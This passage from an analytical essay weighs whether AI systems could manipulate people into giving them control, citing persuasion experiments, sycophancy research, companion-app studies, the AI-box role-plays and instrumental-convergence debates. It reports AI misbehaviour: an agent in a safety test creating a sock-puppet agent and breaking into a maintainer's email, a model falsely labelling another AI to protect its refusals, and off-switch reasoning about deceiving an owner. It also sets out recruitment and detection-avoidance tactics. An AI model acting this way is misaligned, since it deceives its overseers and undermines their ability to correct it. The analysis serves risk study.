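Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources. Appeals to fear or guilt may put people off, since people often become more guarded when they notice someone trying to influence their feelings. But Gemini may also have appealed to guilt only after its arguments had failed to move a stubborn listener, in which case the appeal didn't cause the failure.

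Gemini could also argue its case well without manipulation. If a long list of facts is persuasive, as the contests with human experts suggest, an appeal to fear may add little. An effect could also have gone unnoticed because the cues are hard to count. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones, and the experts hardly agreed with it on those. Such errors would make any real link between cues and success look weaker.

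The differences between subjects depend partly on the cards. In finance, only 17% of people who already leaned towards the favoured fund moved much further towards it after reading the cards, so Gemini had a low figure to beat. In health the figure was 58%, perhaps because the cards looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable when it discussed health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on medical topics made it stick more rigidly to its instructions. A conversation may also be particularly useful for understanding investments.

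Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to act on their views about policy and health, although fewer had strengthened those views. These comparisons pooled all participants in each country, including those who had only read the cards, so they don't show that any nation is easier for an AI to manipulate. The policy questions also differed: Indian participants considered farm subsidies, while Britons considered taxes on private schools.

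The study supports a narrower claim than its title might suggest. Gemini could change people's choices, sometimes by a lot, but most of its influence did not depend on being told to manipulate them. A company that checked its chatbot only for threats and guilt trips could therefore miss much of that influence.

### Manipulation without instructions

When Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, it used manipulative cues in about one in eleven responses. They also had it talk to AI-simulated participants. In those conversations, 22.3% of its responses contained a cue when it had a hidden goal, compared with 1.9% when they asked it to help the simulated person reach a decision without favouring either side. The goal of changing someone's mind was apparently enough to produce some manipulation. A firm that tells a chatbot to sell insurance gives it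 this kind of goal, even if the firm never tells it to appeal to fear.

Training can also make a model try to persuade people when nobody has given it a side to take. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) presented Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, with simulated users who doubted one of 600 claims, and counted how often it tried to convince them. They first adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more "evil" or flattering, which had little consistent effect on how often it tried to persuade. Then they trained it on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims, with all deceptive ones removed. After this training, it tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories 59% of the time, up from 23%, and argued for loosening human control over AI 33% of the time, up from 25%.

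The result is a warning for anyone who trains a model to sell things, but it may be less sinister than it sounds. The model was trained on claims followed by arguments, so it may simply have learned to take a side and argue for it. Nothing suggests that it had a preference about which side won. The study also counted attempts at manipulation, most of which could have been clumsy, and no real people took part.

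Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that making 1% to 5% of the training data misleading was enough to make models dishonest on other subjects.

Dalmiere and colleagues tested their models on people. They trained a small version of Llama in stages, first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people better than the other. Each of 835 Americans read texts from one source about ten political issues. Training on persuasive arguments made the model 73% more effective than training on the conspiracy material alone, while the final stage added almost nothing. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text. This result is surprising because it differs from other studies, possibly in part because participants could only read and not reply.

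The researchers had told these models to be persuasive, so the experiment is not evidence of unprompted manipulation. But it shows how easily developers can remove a safeguard. The original model kept refusing to write persuasive texts, even after other people had altered it to refuse less. It stopped refusing after it was trained on conspiracy websites, which contained no instructions about refusing.

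### Training on users' approval

Developers have also trained manipulation into models by accident. To make a chatbot helpful, they commonly collect people's ratings of its answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so this training produces sycophancy, in which a model flatters its users or tells them what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

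In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that training chatbots on user approval could lead to manipulation as well as flattery. They used simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

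A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o flattered users too much and endorsed some users' bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it concluded that this had weakened the existing signals that limited flattery.

Real conversations now also provide evidence that users reward harmful answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier reply. Developers now use other methods too, such as training on written principles,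 but ratings are still central.

A thumbs-up records how someone feels at the time. A person may be delighted with an angry message Claude drafted to their sister, then regret sending it a week later, when nobody asks for a rating. Many people may also like having someone else decide for them, in which case better ratings would not solve the problem.

### Ordinary conversations

The study by Sharma and colleagues also provides the best available evidence of how often chatbot conversations go wrong in ordinary use. They used an automated system to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them themselves. About one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried this risk.

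The most common cause was flattering agreement, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright invention was less common. In some long conversations, Claude assured users that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches as proof. Usually the user raised a suspicion first, Claude confirmed it, and the user came back with a bigger one. In other conversations, people asked for complete scripts for their love lives, including emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Some who sent the scripted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

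Risks of at least moderate severity appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm were much rarer. About one conversation in 2,100 showed that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 that a user had acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a decision seldom tell the chatbot.

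Claude itself made the classifications. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a loose standard because there were only four levels. The study doesn't compare AI with human advisers, who also flatter people and take their side in quarrels. Anthropic says AI's influence on such personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases, which is compatible with these figures.

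These conversations matter for premise 3 because they show that some people will defer to an AI without any pressure, even on whom to trust and whom to leave. Nothing in them suggests that Claude was trying to get anything out of the users, but an AI that did have such a goal would meet little resistance from these people.

### Attachment to AI

As more people treat AI as a friend, more may become open to this kind of influence. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but the survey cannot show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI. Most did not seem infatuated. In most countries, the most common rating of an AI companionship was "medium",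 and about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

People do confide in AI systems, however. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Someone who tells a system what they are ashamed of gives it better material for guilt and flattery than any of the experimenters had.

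Sharma and colleagues do not count attachment as a harm in itself, but they found that among conversations already at risk, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Attachment may not be the cause, because someone who is desperate may both become attached to a chatbot and make bad decisions.

The protests over GPT-4o show how strong users' attachment to a model can be. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users grew attached to GPT-4o because of its warmth, and they campaigned for it themselves. There is no good evidence that it organised the protests or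 set out to make people defend it.

Exploiting attachment means using it to get something. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how popular companion apps responded in 2025 when users said goodbye. About 40% of the time, the apps tried to make the user feel guilty, acted needy, or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation much longer, often because they were curious or annoyed. Whether the companies designed these replies or training produced them, the replies served the companies, which benefit when people stay.

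The distinction matters when deciding whom to blame, but it does little to protect users. An attachment that began innocently remains if the company changes the system's instructions or a later version has goals of its own. The persuaders in the contests with human experts were strangers with 15 minutes to make their case, whereas a companion app that started recommending a political candidate would be speaking to people who had confided in it for years.

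## From influence over individuals to control over events

A companion app that swung a million votes could decide an election, but the winner would be a human politician with their own plans. To control events, an AI would need people to keep serving its goals after the conversation ended, even when their colleagues objected or the police investigated. Premise 3 depends on whether influence over individuals can add up to control over events.

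### Acting through other people

In response to the objection that AI has no hands, Hinton argues that it could get people to act for it. At a conference in May 2023, he said that if AI systems can't pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers", according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He added that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there, apparently referring to the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

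The forum post *Memetic Judo #2* collects replies to the same objection and points out that a dictator could not invade a country alone either. The 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* treats Hitler's skill at public speaking as the minimum to expect from a superhuman persuader.

Dictators need more than persuasion to rule. A soldier obeys partly because he expects the other soldiers to obey, and to arrest him if he doesn't. Hitler had a party and a private army before he had a government, and he became chancellor because a few conservative politicians thought they could control him. An AI would start with none of this, so it would have to build an organisation or use the authority of people who already run one.

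Paying people is simpler, because they don't have to believe anything. *Memetic Judo #2* suggests that an AI could earn money from remote work such as programming or customer service, and that its helpers could include people who don't know they are working for an AI, people who think it is on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who want to do harm anyway. An AI could divide a dangerous job among people who don't know they are working for it, so that one rents a warehouse, another signs for a delivery and a third installs the equipment, and none of them notices anything odd.

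*Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a billionaire after posting a design on the internet. This shows that someone can make a fortune anonymously, but it's a poor guide to how often that happens, since thousands of other people have launched digital currencies that are now worthless. Money also buys less power than the example suggests. A stranger with a billion dollars can hire many contractors but can't buy an army's loyalty, and large payments leave records with banks, which must verify their customers' identities.

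There is already one report of an AI system inventing allies for itself. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described it in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) relates that a Claude agent, given a challenge by the UK AI Security Institute in a safety test, posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. Social pressure was only one of its methods, as it also broke into the maintainer's email.

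### Advice that nobody checks

An AI would not have to recruit anyone if people in authority already asked it what to do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they had begun to do so. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It also repeats a suspicion, which the government denied, that Trump administration staff used a chatbot to work out tariffs in 2025. The suspicion arose because four popular models recommended much the same odd formula when asked.

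These figures measure how often people consult AI, not how often they defer to it. A doctor who asks AI whether their treatment plan is missing anything still has a plan of their own. The danger of deference grows as the advice improves. If an adviser has been right 500 times in a row, checking the next answer seems like a waste of time, and after a few years there may be nobody left in the office who knows how to check it.

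A human adviser usually influences only one office, but hundreds of officials in different departments may consult the same model. If it gives them all the same bad advice, each may take the others' agreement as independent confirmation.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, accept part of this worry. They expect that requiring a person to approve every action an AI takes will usually either turn that person into a "rubber stamp" or make the firm lose out to a less careful rival. They prefer safeguards such as regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person only when something looks wrong, and giving each system access only to what it needs for its task. They also recommend making actions reversible, which is especially useful against bad advice because the mistake may take months to discover. Such measures would stop an AI adviser from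 moving money itself, but they do much less to stop a minister from moving it on the AI's recommendation.

### Setting people against one another

In the same lectures, Christiano described a way for an AI to gain power without convincing people of anything in particular. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut the AI down, for example, the AI could spread conflicting accounts of what was happening, so that ordinary people couldn't tell whether AI had caused the trouble or the government or technology companies were abusing AI.

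The AI would only have to keep people from agreeing, which is easier than persuading them because they already disagree on most political subjects. Cortés likewise found allies among people who had their own quarrel with the Aztecs. Some people would also have honest reasons to side with the AI's defenders, since a government that seizes data centres in an emergency might well be abusing its powers.

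However, a company can switch off its own servers without public agreement, and before the public even hears about the problem. Confusion would help an AI mainly in a slow crisis, when the system keeps running while legislatures debate and courts hear appeals. There is also much less evidence for this idea than for AI's skill in argument, because the experiments with debaters and canvassers tested one persuader on one listener at a time, not a whole society receiving contradictory messages.

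### The AI-box role-plays

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that a person could not safely guard a superintelligence. The usual proposal for containing one was to keep it in a sealed computer and let it communicate only by text. In 2002, Yudkowsky began offering a bet to people who said that no words could make them let it out. He would play the AI and they would play the gatekeeper in a private chat lasting at least two hours. If they hadn't let him out by the end, he would pay them.

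Nathan Russell took the bet that March for $10, and David McFadzean took it in July for $20. Both let Yudkowsky out. He then wrote down rules for future games. The player in the AI's role could lie but could not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Neither player could reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

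Other people took up the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one of them, Tuxedage, also reported success and found Yudkowsky's rules lacking in several ways.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The secrecy rule is meant to stop onlookers from reading the winning argument and deciding that it would never have worked on them, but it also stops them from checking whether the argument would work on a real guard. There were few players, all of whom had chosen to take part, and a gatekeeper who gave in lost a few dollars but did not release a real AI. Someone who already thought that AI was dangerous might even have decided that a good warning was worth $10.

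The rules also remove most of the protections a real laboratory could have. The gatekeeper has sole power to free the AI and can't consult anyone. If the gatekeeper asks to test a cancer cure the AI has offered, the person playing the AI decides how the test turns out. Yudkowsky suggested variations with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them.

A contributor to *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a games forum, offers real prisoners as a counterexample. Many presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way. The contributor argues that this is because a prison is a system, with checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal guards, and a system can be much harder to persuade than a person.

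The role-plays do give reason to doubt anyone who is sure they are immune because they can't imagine a convincing argument. Russell and McFadzean had made much the same claim beforehand. Their opponent was only human, and a superintelligence might be more persuasive.

### How gullible people are

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than this debate assumes. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have stopped listening, so people must have evolved ways of sorting good information from bad. They compare a message with what they already believe, ask whether the speaker has reason to mislead them, and become warier when accepting a claim would leave them worse off. He thinks that when these checks fail, people are more likely to reject something true than to accept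 something false.

He also argues that mass persuasion is less effective than its reputation suggests. Nazi radio propaganda, for example, seems to have increased hostility to Jews mainly in places where hostility was already strong. On this view, propaganda succeeds by telling people what they want to hear and seldom makes them act against their own interests.

Mercier gives strong reasons to doubt that an AI could talk a whole population into handing over power. His argument is weaker against an AI that has been useful for years, because sensible listeners trust a source with a good record. People's caution about requests that go against their interests also protects them only if they recognise the harm. In 2024, Hong Kong police reported that a finance worker had transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. The worker was trying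 to do the job properly, so an argument about self-interest would have made no difference. Similarly, a contractor who accepts a fair wage from an AI is not acting against their own interests in any way they can see.

Another objection is that reach matters more than persuasive skill. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how much attention they receive than in how persuasive they are. A message that wins over 1% of the ten million people who see it gains 100,000 supporters, while one that wins over 3% of 100,000 people gains only 3,000. An escaped AI could struggle to reach people at all, since many platforms require accounts and proof of identity, and these checks may become stricter as AI improves.

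Hundreds of millions of people use popular chatbots every week, but the chatbots have few chances to raise a particular subject. Velez and colleagues found that their secretly persuasive chatbot could seldom bring up its subject. Competition would also limit chatbots' influence, since the effects may largely cancel out if both sides in a referendum use equally good AI persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the advantage could then pass to whoever supplies the AI, because the supplier decides which positions it will argue for. If both campaigns used the same misaligned model, it could help one side by arguing less persuasively for the other.

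### The prediction about self-interest

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes their 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple automated tools, at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Experiments could in principle settle this. The forecast matters because they think AI will be considerably easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded.

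In the 2026 experiments, training did not keep humans ahead of AI in written argument. AI beat both champion debaters and professional canvassers.

The experiments barely test whether AI can get people to act "against their own self-interest". Participants gave up nothing by changing their view of a government policy, and those in the donation experiment could lose at most £1. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that people often donate willingly, so the result is little evidence of whether AI could get them to do something dangerous. The £1 experiment can't answer that objection, because it put only a twentieth as much money at stake.

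Teams and tools also remain untested, since each debater or canvasser worked alone and could not even copy and paste. In a team, one person could look up facts while another typed, which might close some of the gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor were also unsure how much to allow for minor human limitations such as "limited patience". With that caveat, much of the forecast could still hold, because AI did no better than the coached debaters at human speed and length. Speed probably also matters less when the stakes are high. Someone deciding whether to betray an employer may take weeks, which gives a human persuader plenty of time to write.

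*AI is Not Normal Technology* says the forecast is already being proved wrong. It cites the debates with GPT-4, which measured only opinions, and several real cases, including suicides that people have linked to chatbots and a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a companion app. The acts in these cases were seriously harmful to the people who carried them out, but they don't settle the forecast. Nobody can say whether a trained human manipulator would have had less effect, and it is often unclear how far the person had already gone before the chatbot became involved. The cases are more relevant to premise 3, which doesn't require AI to be better than human manipulators. If a chatbot without any plan can contribute to such acts, one with a plan might find a few people willing to do terrible things.

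Researchers cannot ethically try to persuade volunteers to ruin their lives, so they test harmful persuasion in other ways. *It's the Thought that Counts*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures whether one AI model will try to persuade another, playing a person, on subjects that include conspiracy theories. It does not measure whether the attempt would work. In a follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied with requests concerning extreme topics such as radicalization, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. These results can help someone choose a model, but they provide little evidence of how many real people such a model could recruit.

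A better test would have AI and experienced salespeople compete to sell participants a bad deal. Participants would risk several hundred pounds of their own money, which would be refunded afterwards. Success in this test would still not show that AI could persuade an engineer to commit a crime.

### A few well-placed people

The usual reply to all these objections is that an AI might need to persuade only one person, such as an engineer who can copy the model's weights or an official who can delay an inspection. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems as possible targets. Average effects on volunteers are weak evidence about such cases, because an AI could look for the one person in a hundred who is lonely, in debt or angry with their employer.

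Human attackers have come close to gaining control of computer systems by manipulating one person. For years, one unpaid volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a small file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. From 2021, someone calling themselves Jia Tan contributed helpful work, while other accounts, probably fake, complained to the volunteer about slow progress. The volunteer gradually gave Jia Tan control of the project. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden back door that could have given the attacker access to a vast number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it a few weeks later after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long.

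That case supports the reply, since pressure on one tired person nearly gave a stranger access to much of the internet. But the attempt took more than two years and failed because one person noticed something odd. An AI that approached many people would risk being noticed each time.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that each approach to a well-placed person has a 1% chance of success and that the AI makes 300 approaches. The chance that at least one succeeds is

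1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This looks alarming, but it assumes that nothing happens after a failure. In reality, some of the 299 or so people who refuse would tell somebody. Let s be the chance that an approach succeeds and d the chance that a failed approach exposes the whole effort. If the AI continues until one of these things happens, the chance that success comes first is

s / (s + (1 − s) · d)

With s at 1%, this is about 9% if d is 10% and about 91% if d is 0.1%, even though the AI is equally persuasive in both cases.

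| Chance that an approach succeeds | 10% of failures expose it | 1% of failures expose it | 0.1% of failures expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

The AI's chance of success in the top left cell of the table is 9%. Making the AI ten times as persuasive raises that chance to 53%, and making its failures ten times harder to detect raises it to 50%. The disputed question of whether an AI could recruit the people it needs therefore depends on detection as much as on persuasive skill, although nearly all the experiments have measured skill.

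Most plans would also need more than one person. If an AI needs to recruit five people before anyone exposes it, a 91% chance of recruiting each one gives it a 62% chance of recruiting all five, and a 50% chance of recruiting each one gives it a 3% chance. This assumes that none of the recruits later confesses.

The chance of exposure depends heavily on what the AI asks for. Someone who ignores an advertisement for warehouse work has nothing to report, and a minister who rejects bad advice will probably take it for an honest mistake. But an engineer asked by a chatbot to steal the model's weights has something serious to report. The requests that would give an AI the most power are therefore often the riskiest to make. An AI could reduce this risk by starting with small favours and asking for more only from people who had kept quiet about them, as human spies do.

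Organisations can change these odds without making anyone harder to persuade. They can record conversations with AI systems, reward staff who report strange requests, and send fake requests to see who reports them, as many companies already do with fraudulent emails. They can also require two people to approve anything important. If each has a 1% chance of giving in, independently of the other, both will give in one time in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 3%. Their decisions are not independent if they rely on the same AI for advice, or if the first to give in then persuades the second.

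The calculation also assumes that exposure stops the effort. That is probably true in a company that can switch off a misbehaving system the same afternoon. It is less certain in the crisis Christiano describes, where an engineer releases a recording of the AI's request and half the country thinks the government faked it.

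## Whether an AI would have reason to manipulate people

Premise 4 is that some AI systems would have a reason to manipulate people. Without one, a system able to recruit engineers and mislead ministers would not be dangerous. A user, such as a fraudster, might order a system to manipulate someone. Training might have rewarded manipulation, as it did when developers trained chatbots on users' approval. Or the system might manipulate people to achieve a goal of its own.

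The argument depends mainly on AI systems that choose to manipulate people for their own ends. A chatbot used for fraud stops when the fraudster stops using it, and developers can retrain a system that flatters users once they notice the problem. But a system pursuing its own goal would have reason to hide what it was doing and to resist correction.

### Russell's coffee robot

The best-known account of how an AI could come to have a reason to manipulate people involves no malice. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Extending the argument to manipulation takes a few more steps, each of which assumes something about the robot.

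| Step | What the robot does | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Sets out to bring its owner a coffee | It acts to bring about a result instead of only answering questions |
| The means | Works out that it must reach the café, pay and come back | It plans several moves ahead |
| Staying switched on | Sees that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way | It knows about the switch, keeps its goal over time, and places no value on obeying |
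| Gaining influence | Makes friends with the café staff and gets its own bank card | The goal is big or lasting enough for extra power to repay the effort |
| Influencing whoever could intervene | Tells its owner that touching the switch is dangerous | Manipulation works better than asking, and nothing in the goal counts against it |

The argument that an AI would try to stay switched on rests on arithmetic. Suppose that a robot scores 1 for success, nothing else counts, and there is a 1% chance that its owner will switch it off. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the owner alone and 1 if it can safely disable the owner first, so it disables the owner if it can. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" in a 2019 online exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

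The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If an attack had a 5% chance of getting the robot stopped, the robot's score for attacking would fall to 0.95, and it should leave its owner alone. Russell replied that his example contained no such risk. But Zador's point makes manipulation more likely relative to violence, since people seldom retaliate against a reassuring lie. If the lie has only a 0.1% chance of backfiring, the robot scores 0.999 by lying, which is higher than its score for attacking or doing nothing.

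Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, thought designers would prevent all this with safeguards, just as carmakers fit brakes. In the example, a penalty for lying worth 1% of a coffee would be enough to keep the robot honest. Russell answered that people give powerful systems the wrong objective all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that the company had chosen the wrong objective at first. A penalty also covers only the behaviour its designers thought of, so a robot that loses points for lying may still mislead its owner with true statements.

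Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. That seems a fair description of the disagreement, though none of them could show that the chance was that high.

Russell's remedy is to make the robot unsure what people want. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that coffee would do its owner good, worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that it would do harm, worth −20, perhaps because of a heart condition. Fetching the coffee regardless scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the owner knows whether coffee would be harmful and will press the off switch when it would, leaving the switch alone scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The robot then has a reason to keep the switch working and no reason to mislead its owner, because the owner's decision gives it information it lacks.

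This depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, leaving the switch alone scores 8 − 12e, which is below 4 when e is more than a third. A system much more capable than people may think they are often wrong, which would give it a reason to overrule them.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a highly intelligent system would not necessarily see that deceiving people over a cup of coffee is absurd. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that a system pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which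 can serve any purpose.

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, an AI could know every moral truth and still not be moved to act on any of them. Bostrom's thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire might outweigh moral knowledge, or a system might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging his life around it.

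The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. Neither version shows that developers are likely to build such an agent. Bostrom thought an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. Language models have made that less obvious, because they learn a great deal about human values from human writing before anyone gives them a task.

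David Thorstad (2026) emphasises this change in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He recounts that simple systems have often learned the wrong goal. One system, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. But when Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Hinton made a similar point in September 2026, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He said that a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that nobody had meant that.

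Hinton added that today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal they are given, rather than human well-being. An AI can understand an instruction without caring about the people who gave it, and understanding people well also makes it better able to manipulate them.

Moral concern can even motivate deception. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused, for example, to help maintain a system for monitoring citizens, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers said that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label 74% of the time. When they said that the opposite label would be penalised, it gave the false label 3% of the time. Given an explicit option to decline, it still gave the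 false label 17% of the time.

Lynch and colleagues selected cases that Claude models were likely to care about, so the rates should not be taken as rates for ordinary work. Many people would sympathise with the model's refusals, but it still misled the people it was working for. An AI with good values and too much confidence in them could manipulate people for what it believes is their own benefit.

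### The drive to dominate

LeCun and Zador had started the 2019 exchange with "Don't Fear the Terminator," an article in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as violent primates. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. AI never went through natural selection, they argued, so it has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in.

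The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the same objection. In a passage that Shermer (2017) quotes, he wrote that fears of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He suggested that AI might just as well develop along female lines, able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

These are good reasons not to expect an AI to enjoy power, but they do not answer the coffee robot argument, because the robot has no instincts and its only goal is coffee. Bostrom compares such instrumental goals to filing a tax return. Nobody has a drive to file one, but most people do because not filing would get in the way of everything else they want.

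LeCun replied that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would dominate one another too. But an orangutan probably can't work out that controlling its neighbours would secure its food supply ten years from now. People can make such plans, and under premise 1, AI will make better ones.

Modern AI may have indirectly picked up some of the drive to dominate that evolution gave humans. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a large amount of fiction in which machines have that drive too.

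### Short errands and long projects

LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to stay switched on. The philosopher Maarten Boudry generalises this in *What Does AI Want?*. He contrasts the lasting drives of living things with the goals of AI systems, which he describes as narrow, short-sighted and dependent on context.

Bostrom accepts part of this objection, since his argument for self-preservation applies only to goals that extend some way into the future. He also notes that a program which can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, so it might protect its goals more than its own existence. A chatbot that answers one question and forgets it would gain little from influencing people. The objection is a good argument for giving AI short, limited tasks, but developers have commercial reasons to build agents that can run a project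 for months, because firms want them. Some goals, such as "make as much money as possible", are also never finished.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, complained that both sides of the 2019 debate missed the real question of how likely it is that seeking power would be the best plan, or that training would produce power-seeking. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) approaches this question by supposing we know nothing about an agent's final goals and asking what most goals would favour.

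Suppose an AI must choose between two doors, and outcomes A, B and C are equally likely to be its favourite. The first door lets it choose between A and B, and the second leads only to C. The first door offers the AI's favourite two times out of three, so the door with more options is better for most goals. In this sense, power is useful for almost any goal. But if the doors lead to "A or B" and "B or C", neither offers more power, and nobody can predict the choice without knowing what the AI wants. The choice between winning over a minister and earning a million dollars may be like this, because each makes different things possible.

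Whatever an AI's goal, an option that lets it bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other. Tarsney therefore concludes that the argument predicts little about many ordinary choices but more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If so, the good behaviour of today's weaker systems is poor evidence about much stronger ones, because today's systems never face the choice where the argument's prediction is clearest.

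Thorstad thinks an agent may not seek power even when it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the argument need to show that AI systems would pursue power so ruthlessly that humanity would permanently lose control, and he finds that neither their informal arguments nor their theorems show this.

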